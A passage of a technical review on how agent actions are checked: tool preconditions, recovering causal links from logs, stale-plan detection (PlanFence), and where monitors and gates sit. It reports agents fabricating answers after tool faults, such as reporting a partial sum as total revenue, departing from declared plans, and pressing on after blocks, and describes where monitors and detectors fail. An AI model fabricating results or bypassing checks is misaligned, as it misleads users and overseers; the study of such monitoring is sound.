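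In Batole and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to transfer $500 to Alice if the balance exceeds $1,000. The plan has two steps. Checking the balance establishes that the balance is known, which the transfer requires. If the agent tries to transfer the money first, the program blocks the call and returns a message to check the balance.

However, the steps leave out the user's condition that the balance exceed $1,000. The transfer requires only that the balance is known, so the precondition test would pass with $600 in the account. The step also asks the user to confirm the transfer, so the user may notice the problem even though the program would not detect it.

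The set of postconditions is also an unreliable record of the world. The program adds a fact when it approves an action, without testing the result, and the published method has no rule for removing facts, so "tested" would stay in the set after the colleague's edit. If a blocked agent fails to find an acceptable alternative in three attempts, it goes ahead with its last proposal anyway, unless that proposal is to declare the task finished.

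Batole and colleagues tested RefineAct on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the runs. The agent committed a safety violation in 77% of the tasks without RefineAct and in 39% with it. Helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a 0-to-3 scale, so the agent did not become safer merely by doing less.

| Decision on a proposed action | Share of 1,081 actions |
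|---|---|
| Approved | 50.7% |
| Sent back for revision | 27.0% |
| Approved after the user's confirmation | 21.4% |
| Rejected because of dangerous text | 0.9% |

The actions sent back had an unmet precondition or were attempts to finish too early. In 198 of these 292 cases (68%), the agent found an action that the program approved.

The researchers did not test RefineAct with parts removed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the chain of preconditions. The confirmations affected almost as many actions as the chain did and could account for a large share of the improvement. The paper also names o1 as the agent's model when describing the implementation, but GPT-4o-mini as the model for both versions in the evaluation. If only the RefineAct version used o1, some of the improvement may come from the stronger model.

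Even when every contract is correct, an agent can do the wrong thing if the request is misunderstood. *GIST-CMTF* (Suresh Babu and Shukla, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "take care of this email". If a program decides that the goal is to delete it, every step can satisfy its contract and the user still loses the email. In tests with 120 tasks and seven models, agents pursued the wrong goal 19.4% of the time when the program always used its best guess, and 2.5% of the time when it could ask the user about unclear requests.

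### Missing and unnecessary conditions

Because of the qualification problem, even a careful author will leave some preconditions out of a contract. A result test helps with some of these omissions. For example, if the deployment needs a valid security certificate and the certificate has expired, the new version doesn't start and the test detects the failure. The damage may be small if the agent can restart the old version. But a result test can't make up for omitting the precondition "tested", because untested code usually starts normally. Authors should therefore concentrate on preconditions whose violation the result test would miss, and on those that prevent damage that is hard to undo.

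The largest measurement of missing conditions concerns calls to language models, not tools. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 places in 40 popular open-source agents where the program calls a model and uses its reply. For each place, one language model listed the necessary constraints from a description of the call's purpose, without seeing the code. A second model extracted the constraints in the code, and a third compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked the work, but only a sample of it in some steps.

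Of the 2,699 expected constraints, 63% were absent, incomplete or otherwise unmet. Although 82% of the places had checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% met their whole contract. For example, one research agent asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". If the model writes "no" in lower case, the agent approves the topic.

The 63% figure depends on which constraints count as necessary. Weng and colleagues accepted a constraint only if it prevented a specific failure and did not reject legitimate behaviour. Both are good tests for any precondition. They also searched for security consequences and found that 114 of about 1,700 gaps could lead to harm. That search excluded every gap that arose before the model's reply, so it does not measure how dangerous missing preconditions are.

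RefineAct's remaining failures provide weaker evidence. The agent still committed violations in 47% of the finance tasks. Batole and colleagues attribute this partly to conditions the model may have left out, such as checking who owns an account before a transfer, but they do not count how many failures had this cause.

Researchers have measured unnecessary conditions even less. ToolGate's 29.4% and RefineAct's 27.0% count all blocked calls, including those that would have been fine. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asks about the weather in New York, and a tool reports 72 degrees and sunshine. This answers the question, but the contract also requires the humidity, so ToolGate discards the result and calls another weather service. This unnecessary condition leads to only one extra call here, but it could stop a task altogether if no other tool were available.

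*Contract2Tool* doesn't directly measure how often preconditions wrongly block calls. Its closest figure is that the agent had no tool to use at 7.8% of decision points, but those gaps came mainly from missing effects. The F1 scores combine missing and unnecessary preconditions. A more direct test would run the blocked calls in a copy of the system and count how many succeed without doing harm.

### Can a model write the conditions for its own actions?

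How well models write conditions seems to depend on the task. In *Contract2Tool*, the models identified nearly all the preconditions, but they only had to choose facts from a fixed vocabulary for a documented tool. Turning a free description into a complete formal model is harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the correct meaning. These figures come from a single benchmark and may not apply to current models.

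A program can easily find errors in a translation's syntax, but not in its meaning. RefineAct runs its specifications through a Prolog interpreter and asks the model to correct any syntax errors. The specification for the transfer to Alice passes this check even though it leaves out the $1,000 limit, because it is still valid Prolog.

Being able to write a precondition also does not ensure that an agent will obey it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four LLMs on 50 tasks written in ordinary language, 40 of which had a solution. The descriptions stated what every action required, and each action was checked against a hidden PDDL model to determine whether it was possible.

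| | Complete plan written in advance | One action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Best success rate on solvable tasks | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Failures caused by a false precondition | 89% | 84% |

When acting step by step, the agents could ask for the current state at any time, but they did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In another setup, the same model reviewed each action before it took effect. False preconditions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with this reviewer and 67% without it. The reviewer read the same history as the agent and could not look up the state itself.

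These results are a good reason to have a program test the preconditions. They don't show that models write bad preconditions, because a model may be able to write a rule correctly and still fail to track whether it is satisfied. The four models tested were also older and not trained for long reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models may do better.

A check by a program offers little protection if the same mistake affects both the plan and the contract. Suppose a model overlooks an important condition in 10% of its plans and in 10% of its contracts. Both go wrong in 1% of tasks if the mistakes are independent, but in as many as 10% if they come from the same misunderstanding, and the check stops none of those failures. Batole and colleagues acknowledge that if the model misinterprets the user's request, RefineAct enforces the misinterpretation.

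It therefore helps if the agent that makes the plan doesn't also write the contracts. Weng and colleagues hid the code from the model that wrote the expected constraints, because someone who reads the code first tends to repeat its omissions. Another model or a person could likewise write an agent's contracts from the organization's rules before the agent makes a plan. Suresh Babu and Iyer recommend that people be able to review learned contracts, especially for tools that send, delete or share something. For the release, someone on the team would have to read four short contracts and notice if "tested" was missing from the last one.

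## How can causal links be recovered when the agent writes no explicit plan?

A causal link connects two steps, unlike a tool contract, which covers a single call. A planner has both steps in its plan, but a language-model agent often chooses each call only after reading the previous result, so there is no list of steps to extract links from. A program can prompt the agent for a plan, build links from a log of what each step read and wrote, or infer the order of steps from many past runs.

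### Asking the agent to declare a plan

One way to recover causal links is to have the agent write a plan before acting. A monitor could then combine the declared steps with tool contracts and search backwards for the links, as in a classical plan. This works only if the agent follows the declared plan.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested whether three models followed their declared plans on household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The model wrote a plan and then chose one action at a time. It could read the plan throughout but didn't have to follow it. A program checked whether the run contained the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

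| Runs that kept to the declared plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out Gemma's 12.1%. Agents kept to long plans least often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of plans with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones.

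These percentages are rough because it is hard to judge whether a run followed a plan. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program agreed little with two human annotators (kappa of 0.31 and 0.34), but the humans agreed with each other hardly more (0.35). The program's failures to recognize completed steps also lower scores more on longer plans. If it missed 15% of completed steps, an agent that followed every plan perfectly would score 44% on five-step plans and 32% on seven-step plans. Errors at that rate would not explain a score near zero on plans of eight to ten steps.

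An agent can depart from its plan and still complete the task. DeepSeek's model completed 48.0% of the ALFWorld tasks but kept to its plan in only 27.4% of runs, so at least a fifth of all runs succeeded after departing from the plan. In those runs, a monitor that relied on the declared plan would have checked conditions the agent no longer needed and missed others it now depended on.

An executor can instead give the model one declared step at a time. When DeepSeek had to follow a fixed plan, its success rate rose from 48.0% to 55.6% on ALFWorld but fell from 47.2% to 37.2% on WebArena. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent under eight variations of an instructed plan and found that a poor plan hurt performance more than having no plan. Requiring a plan only for monitoring could therefore make the agent worse at its task.

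### Building links from what each step reads and writes

A log of tool calls is a more dependable source because it contains what the agent did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agent runs, points out that the order of the calls is not enough, since one call can follow another without depending on it. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) gives a simple rule for finding dependencies, in which a program connects each step that reads an item to the step that wrote it. If the system logs both the read and the write, this is "a lookup, not an inference". The program also connects a call to an earlier result if the call contains an identifier from that result.

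Suppose the release runs without interference and the system logs every read and write, with version numbers.

| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| a1: test | code version 3, test settings version 1 | test report 1 |
| a2: back up | database version 7 | backup 1 |
| a3: migrate | backup 1, database version 7 | database version 8 |
| a4: deploy | code version 3, test report 1, database version 8 | running service |

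Connecting each read to the last write recovers three of the five links in the original plan: the test report from a1 to a4, the backup from a2 to a3, and the migrated database from a3 to a4. It misses the two links to the goal because no step reads the backup or the running service for the goal.

The log also contains dependencies that the written plan left out. In the plan, a1 has no preconditions, but in the log, the test report depends on the code and the test settings. If somebody changes the settings, the report may no longer apply, even though the code is the same. The log also records which data a backup holds, which the fact "backup" did not. Backup 1 came from database version 7, so a program can distinguish it from a later backup of the migrated data.

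The colleague's edit creates code version 4 but does not change test report 1, so the link from a1 to a4 looks intact if the program checks only the last write to the report. To detect the edit, the program also has to compare the code version tested for the report with the current one. Every stored result therefore has to include the versions of its inputs.

A log cannot contain an assumption the agent never checked. If the migration needs 50 gigabytes of free disk space and no step checks the disk, the log has no entry to compare. The log also has no entries for steps the agent has not yet taken. Just before the migration, it contains only the rows for a1 and a2, so nothing in it connects the test report to a future deployment. A program that used only these rows would let the migration go ahead.

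Information can also pass through the model's own text. If an agent reads a server's address and several steps later describes the server in its own words, an exact search for the address would miss the connection. *AgentTrails* (2026) uses a language model to review possible connections, but keeps these separate from the exact ones so that people can check them. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which traces damage from wrong entries in an agent's memory, builds its graph only from identifiers that the agent's software records. It warns that missing records hide some of the damage and that false connections lead the program to discard sound results.

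### Holding current information and having planned from it

Many agents store decisions about future steps, even if they never write a complete plan. For example, one agent may save "migrate, then deploy" in a shared memory for another to carry out. If the entry includes the versions of its inputs, a program can check the decision before the first step runs. This partly makes up for the log's lack of rows for future steps.

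*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) introduces PlanFence for this case. In the paper's example, one agent stores a plan to ship an order, and the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, and ships the order anyway. Both are the newest versions in memory, but the plan was based on the requirement from before the cancellation, so checking that the agent's information is up to date would not reveal the problem.

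PlanFence therefore compares three versions. For an action a, the developer declares a set D(a) of items whose changes matter. For each item x in this set, $F_a(x)$ is the version behind the plan, $C_a(x)$ is the version that the executing agent holds, and $H(x)$ is the current version according to the item's owner, the one program allowed to change it. The action may go ahead only if

$$F_a(x) = C_a(x) = H(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in D(a).$$

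To find $F_a(x)$, the program starts at the stored plan and follows the recorded inputs backwards until it reaches a declared item. In the release, the plan's input is the test report, and the report's input is code version 3. If the developer has declared the code relevant to the migration, the comparison just before a3 has four possible outcomes.

| Situation | Behind the plan | Held by the agent | Current | Response |
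|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has edited the code | 3 | 3 | 3 | migrate |
| The agent has not seen the edit | 3 | 3 | 4 | fetch version 4 and replan |
| The agent has read the new code | 3 | 4 | 4 | replan |
| The plan came from an agent with newer code | 4 | 3 | 4 | fetch version 4 and replan |

A check that compares only the agent's copy with the current version would approve the third row. PlanFence's replan in the fourth row is a precaution and may be unnecessary, since the plan already uses the current code.

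After a mismatch, the agent gets one chance to replan from the current information, and the program runs the comparison again. If any versions still differ, or a record is missing, PlanFence blocks the action. This rule would prevent the endless loop that occurs when a colleague edits the code every time the tests finish. The agent would test version 4 and make a new plan, the program would find version 5, and PlanFence would block the migration.

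The new plan must also be based on a new test. If the model keeps the old test report and adds code version 4 as a second input, the program finds that the plan depends on two versions of the code and blocks the action. But if the model drops the report and makes a plan directly from version 4, all three versions match and the program allows untested code through. The comparison checks whether the plan's inputs are current but not whether the plan is right, so the deployment still needs a contract that requires "tested".

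The developer's declaration matters just as much, because PlanFence never asks the model what an action depends on. Application code supplies that list and records the inputs of every stored plan. The migration itself uses only the database and the backup, and a developer who declared only those would get no warning about changes to the code. Declaring too many items can cause needless replans and blocks, but PlanFence doesn't check undeclared items for changes.

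### What the PlanFence experiments measured

Chen and colleagues first ran 30 five-agent workflows with no check. In 28 of them, the plan came from the original requirement, which had since changed. The executing agent had the new requirement in 25 of those runs, and in 15 of these 25 it still took the wrong action. The researchers had set out to count agents with an outdated copy of the requirement. They found only 3, below their threshold of 15, and defined the measure of stale plans after looking at the runs. They therefore treat these results as motivation for the next experiments and not as a test.

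They then gave S-Bus, an existing checking program, different information and counted the conflicts it detected. S-Bus normally compares the current versions with those the agent read during its own session.

| Program and information | Agent made the plan itself | Agent inherited the plan |
|---|---|---|
| S-Bus with the session's reads | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| S-Bus with the versions behind the plan | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
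| PlanFence | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

One PlanFence trial in each column timed out during startup. The jump from 0 to 30 follows from the test's design. An agent that inherits a plan never read the old requirement, so its session log contains nothing to compare. The result is still useful because it shows that developers could keep their existing checking program if they pass on the missing versions.

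In another 30 live workflows, covering reservations, order fulfilment and deployments, the requirement changed once after planning. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a method that kept the same records in one shared store. A method that only refreshed the agent's information completed none, but that comparison was too easy because the refresh came after the model had chosen its action. When the researchers refreshed the information before the choice, the agent took the correct action in 28 of 30 runs. All 30 tasks still failed, because a later agent, the auditor, worked from the old requirement and issued a wrong correction. PlanFence also passed the new requirement to the auditor. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every agent received current information before acting, which is simpler and might work almost as well.

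In a control test where nothing changed, 2 of 30 recorded decisions were wrong even though all their inputs were current. When the researchers simulated a two-second replan and changed a declared item twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials. All 30 finished when the same number of changes affected only other items. An input can also change after a successful comparison but before the action takes effect.

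The researchers measured delays by replaying recorded decisions over simulated mobile networks. PlanFence added between 143 and 237 milliseconds per action at rates from one change every four actions to 16 changes per action. Announcing every change to all agents added 52 milliseconds at the lowest rate and 1,196 at the highest. Announcements were as fast or faster up to about one change per action, and PlanFence was faster at the higher rates tested. With 128 shared items and one declared dependency, PlanFence sent 8.1 kibibytes per action, about a tenth of the data sent when checking every item. This saving disappeared when an action depended on all the items. These delays would matter little for a software release whose tests take minutes.

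The live experiments used a single model, and record-keeping was simple because each plan depended on one requirement, which the test software supplied and logged. A programming agent that reads 40 files before planning would need a much longer declaration, and the experiments don't show how well developers would write it.

### Inferring the order from past runs

If an organization has run the same procedure many times, a program can infer which steps must come before others. If two steps appear in either order across successful runs, neither step needs the other. If one step always comes first, that order may be necessary or just the agents' habit.

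*De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system called BPOP. It treats every successful run as one possible ordering of an unknown partial-order plan and estimates how probable each candidate plan is. The calculation assumes that an agent chooses among steps whose prerequisites are complete and prefers those that many other steps depend on, but it allows for occasional errors in the log. BPOP then computes a probability for each dependency and by default keeps those with a probability of at least one third. This low threshold makes sense because a missing dependency can crash a run, whereas an unnecessary one only prevents steps from running in parallel.

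In the release, the tests are independent of both the backup and the migration. Suppose half the past runs used the order a1, a2, a3, a4 and the other half used a2, a1, a3, a4. The logs then contain the tests and the backup in both orders, but the tests always precede the migration, so BPOP would probably infer that the migration depends on the tests. The team would like this result, but BPOP would be just as likely to adopt an order that served no purpose.

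Li and colleagues tested BPOP on six procedures for setting up cloud servers and networks, for which experts had written down the true dependencies. They varied the share of pairs of independent steps that appeared in both orders. The table shows F1 scores for the inferred dependencies.

| Independent pairs in both orders | F1 score | Runs with all required steps | Share needing a language model's help | Tokens per task |
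|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.33 | 71% | 50% | 32,208 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 58% | 50% | 29,359 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 75% | 33% | 17,479 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 100% | 0% | about 583 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 100% | 0% | about 583 |

The sharp improvement between 80% and 90% means a large collection of runs may still be too uniform to learn from. Nobody can calculate this percentage exactly without already knowing the true dependencies. A separate summary of the results gives BPOP an F1 score of 0.95 at full variety, compared with 0.60 for the best established method. Even at full variety, 15% of the successful runs violated the order BPOP inferred, so some of its constraints were unnecessary.

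A program that followed the inferred order without help completed four of the six procedures. With a language model available to help, it completed all six and used 79,406 tokens in total. An agent that reasoned through every step completed four and used 381,794 tokens. Six procedures are too few for a reliable comparison of success rates, and the token counts exclude the runs needed to learn the order.

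An inferred order is not enough for monitoring, because it doesn't include the condition that connects two steps. BPOP could learn that the tests come before the deployment, but not that the deployment needs a test of the current code. After the colleague's edit, the tests would still have come first, so a monitor that checked only the order would allow the deployment. The inferred order could still help predict future steps, which a log doesn't contain. If past runs show that a deployment follows the migration and reads the test report, a program can check the report's inputs before it allows the migration.

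### Withdrawing what depended on a lost fact

Truth maintenance uses the same records for an agent's beliefs. In Jon Doyle's 1979 method, a program stores the reasons for each belief. When a reason fails, the program withdraws every belief that depended on it, directly or indirectly, unless that belief still has other support. In the release, the edit would remove the support for "the current code has passed its tests" and for the decision to deploy. If an automatic test server had meanwhile tested version 4, both could stay.

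*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the long-term memory of language-model agents. When new information arrives, a language model decides which stored entries it replaces. A program then follows the dependencies from those entries and updates the status of each affected entry. In the release example, PACMI would mark "the code is version 3" as superseded and "the current code has passed its tests" as needing verification, and would keep the decision to deploy only as history. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still answer questions about the past. It answered all such questions correctly with PACMI, compared with 42% when a language model rewrote outdated entries instead.

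PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, and the best competing method made 29. This is weak evidence for the value of following dependencies, because PACMI made 11 errors without that step, and a difference of eight could be due to chance (p = 0.057). A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question accounted for much more of the improvement. Each test case had only six stored entries, and the model usually saw most of them along with the new information, so it could often work out the consequences itself. The researchers also supplied the dependencies by hand, so the results don't show whether a program could find them in ordinary text.

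*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to look for causal links when an agent leaves a team and returns after others have changed the shared work. TRACE first removes entries that a record explicitly marks as replaced or revoked. The language model then searches for events that may have undermined an entry without mentioning it, and a second step verifies each suspected case. For example, a change of destination makes a saved train recommendation useless even if nobody withdraws it.

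The table shows overall accuracy on the part of the STALE benchmark that contains such indirect changes.

| Model | Best of five simpler methods | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26.9% | 54.4% |

Removing the search for indirect changes lowered Qwen's score by 25.8 points, which is much stronger evidence for dependency tracking than PACMI provides. TRACE brought no consistent benefit where the records stated every replacement explicitly. With Qwen, its accuracy fell from 73% in the earliest group of cases to 43% in the latest, as the agent's absence grew longer. In a smaller test, CUPMem, which updates the memory whenever new information arrives, scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9% but used four times as many tokens. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE lets outdated information through when it misses a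 dependency and loses useful information when it infers a false one.

Research agents have a similar problem when they settle on a conclusion too early. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) stores an agent's sources, claims, plans and drafts as a graph. If later evidence contradicts a conclusion, a program withdraws it and the work that rested on it, but keeps findings with independent support. The system also blocks risky conclusions before the agent adopts them. With GPT-4o, later evidence contradicted 13.1% of adopted conclusions, compared with 31.7% without the system. Most of this drop must come from blocking, since a withdrawal happens only after a conclusion has been contradicted. Across four models, agents using the system found 3.6 percentage points more of the expected insights. The researchers did not test how accurately the system builds its graph.

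Other recent systems differ mainly in where the reasons come from. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) finds exactly the claims that its records show depend on a withdrawn one, while the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) has a model extract the reasons from conversations. Both kinds of system must still repair the affected entries after finding them. *MemShift* (2026) observes that build systems, which recompile a program's files when their inputs change, benefit from this kind of tracking because recompiling always gives the same result. Rerunning a reliable test suite is similar, but a new plan from a language model can contain new errors.

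### What the model was given and what it relied on

All these records show which information was available to the model when it made a decision, but not which parts influenced the decision. *GRADE* (2026), a method for representing agent runs as graphs, separates the order of steps from the dependencies between them. It notes that in one existing kind of graph, a routine may be connected to an input it ignores.

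In Chen and colleagues' first 30 workflows, 28 agents inherited a stale plan, and 10 of them took the correct action anyway. If the plans had included the versions of their inputs, PlanFence would have stopped all 28 agents, so 36% of its alarms would have interrupted an agent that was about to act correctly. A replan took only about 0.6 seconds of model time in the later live workflows, but a needless one in the release could add an hour of tests.

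The share of needless alarms grows with the number of recorded inputs. Suppose an agent reads 20 files before it plans, its plan depends on only two of them, and each file has an independent 2% chance of changing before the next action. A program that checks all 20 files raises an alarm 33% of the time, but at least one of the two important files has changed in only 4% of cases, so nearly nine in ten alarms are unnecessary. Even a change to an important file may be harmless, for example if the colleague only corrected a spelling mistake in a comment.

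The agent could name the inputs it used, but its explanation may not match what influenced its choice. A more direct test would be to change one input, run the model again and check whether the decision changes. This takes at least one extra model call for each input. A single rerun is also unreliable, because agents often behave differently on identical tasks, as Kraishan's experiment showed.

Comparing versions first and examining only the inputs that have changed takes less work. If the code differs from version 3, a program can ignore changes to comments and rerun the tests for any other change. A language model could judge less clear cases, such as whether a revised requirement affects the plan, but its mistakes would allow some outdated plans to proceed. For an irreversible action, it is safer to treat every changed input as important.

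When an agent relies on something it never looked up, the dependency is harder to detect because comparing records can't reveal it. A tool contract can help by forcing the lookup. If the migration's contract requires 50 gigabytes of free space, a program has to check the free space before the call and log the amount with the time. Later checks can then detect that another process has filled the disk, even if the model never considered disk space when planning.

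## Which component should make the check, and how close to the action?

Several components can run a check such as comparing versions or testing disk space. The acting model can make the check while it reasons, or a second model can review the run. A gate, which is program code outside the model, can stop a tool call before it takes effect. The tool can test a condition at the moment it makes the change.

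| Place of the check | Information available | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting model | the request, its own reasoning and the tool results so far | accepts a plausible result that is wrong or out of date | a little more text per step |
| Second model | usually the same record of the run | objects to sound work, or makes the same mistake as the acting model | extra model calls |
| Gate before the call | the proposed call, a log and any system the gate can query | enforces a wrong rule, or lacks the right one | milliseconds per call, plus the work of writing rules |
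| Tool, during the change | the current state of its own system | misses conditions in other systems and in later steps | a change to the tool |

After the colleague's edit in the release, both models have only a test report that still shows a pass, unless one of them rereads the code. A gate can read the code just before the deployment (a4), and the deploy tool can compare versions as it deploys the code.

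### The acting model's own check

A model that checks its own work needs no extra software and already has the user's request in its context, but it often accepts whatever a tool returns. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) made tools fail and measured the consequences.

The agents worked with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. In each faulted run, a program set up one tool call to fail in one of nine ways, such as a timeout, a denied permission or a result with rows missing. Each of the 30 tasks had another route to the answer. Four models produced 2,100 faulted runs, and another model compared every final answer with the known solution. An answer counted as fabricated if the agent asserted wrong or unsupported values. It counted as an honest failure if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable.

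| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered at similar rates, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. The kind of fault had an even larger effect than the choice of model.

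| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |

In one run with missing data, the agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates how often damaged data misleads agents, because it counts all 324 runs that were meant to have this fault. The fault occurred in only 307 of them, and in 84 of those it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate among those runs was about 56%.

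Kaynar and colleagues also kept the point of failure fixed and varied only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. In 554 of 609 runs with incomplete or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. A repeat would have returned the same damaged data, so the agent would have needed a different check, such as comparing the number of rows with an independent count.

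Two changes to the agents show the limits of their own checks. When agents did not write out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. An instruction to report unavailable data and never invent values lowered fabrication to 13.7%. It helped most when the tool returned an explicit error. When part of the data was missing, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because the instruction can't help an agent that hasn't noticed that data is missing.

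### Review by a second model

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor built around Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After an error appeared in a run, the monitor reviewed every step and could give advice up to five times. It also checked the final answer before the agent submitted it.

Most of the final check was ordinary code. If the task required a sum, average or count, a program recalculated it from the rows the tools had returned. For other answers, the program searched the tool outputs for the main values and flagged the answer if none appeared there. If an answer contained no value to check, the program sent it back for the agent to restate. The model handled only the remaining cases, and checked only whether the agent had answered the wrong question. The agent could revise a flagged answer once.

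| Version | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Monitor without the model's final check | 13.4% | 31.9% | 54.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 33.0% | 56.3% |

An earlier version asked the model directly whether an answer was fabricated. Of its 118 objections, 46 concerned wrong answers and 39 concerned correct ones. The program is more reliable at detecting fabrication because it compares the answer with recorded outputs, but it still misread some calculations and rejected some correct answers. With the full monitor, Claude Haiku's fabrications fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

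The monitor helped least with missing data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error had triggered the review. An answer calculated from half the rows also passes the program's checks, since it agrees with the rows the agent received. The release has the same problem, because the old test report would support the agent's claim that it deployed tested code.

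The improvement requires a considerable number of extra model calls, 6.4 per run for an agent that takes 11 steps on average. The experiment did not test the advice without the final check, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Correct answers increased most for the two Llama models, by about 20 percentage points each, which is consistent with much of the benefit coming from a stronger model's advice.

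#### Why detection scores can mislead

A reviewer can also read a finished run and estimate whether it failed. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that such detectors can score well without analyzing what the agent did, because failed runs are often longer and counting steps can separate many of them from successful ones. On 660 customer-service runs, the number of steps gave an AUROC of 0.716, where 0.5 is chance. A language model acting as judge called 99% of the runs failures, and its stated probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.433, no better than chance.

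Run length is also an inconsistent signal of failure. Transcript length scored 0.740 in the airline tasks but 0.456 in the retail tasks, because failed runs there were slightly shorter. A detector that learned to use run length from one company's logs may therefore be useless on another's.

Labelling habits cause a similar problem for programs that try to identify the step where a run went wrong. On the data sets Naagarajan and Streif examined, a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Many agents fail by stopping early, and the convention is to label the step where they stopped. To find a real turning point, the researchers replayed each run and looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance.

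Their own detector needs access to the acting model's internals, because it measures how far the model's activations are from those in successful runs. It scored 0.787, but only 0.624 on a subset of runs without any tool error. Only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded, so the data come from an unusually unreliable agent.

When failures are rare, many of a detector's alarms are false, as with unreliable checks of a single condition. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the detector's scores to decide which runs a person should review first. This helps with reviewing finished runs, but it can't stop a migration before it starts.

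### Fixed rules to detect trouble and a model to advise

LivePlan, a monitor for programming agents, uses a second model in a more limited way. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* that a model asked both to judge a run and to give advice tends to find a problem whether or not one exists. In one of their examples, an agent had just opened the code that contained the bug. An advisor that reviewed the run every five steps wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and sent the agent back to searching.

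LivePlan uses fixed rules to detect problems. Before each action, a program updates a record of the agent's phases (finding the bug, reproducing it, patching the code and validating the patch) and of any repeated actions or thoughts. It blocks repeated loops and actions that skip a phase, such as submitting a patch without validating it. If the agent has merely spent more than seven steps in one phase or returned to an earlier action, the program lets it continue but adds advice. The advice comes from a stronger model, or is a prewritten message if that model has given advice within the last five steps.

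The table shows the share of bugs fixed on the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, a set of problems from real software projects.

| Method | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| Rules with prewritten advice | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Advisor every five steps, no rules | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| LivePlan | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

The advisor without rules fixed slightly more bugs that the unmonitored agents had missed, 99 against LivePlan's 92. But it also failed to fix 44 bugs that those agents had fixed, compared with 11 for LivePlan. These counts cover only runs in which each method intervened, and some outcomes would have changed in any second run. Still, they suggest that LivePlan's main advantage is disrupting fewer good runs. LivePlan added an average of about $0.08 per problem across the tests.

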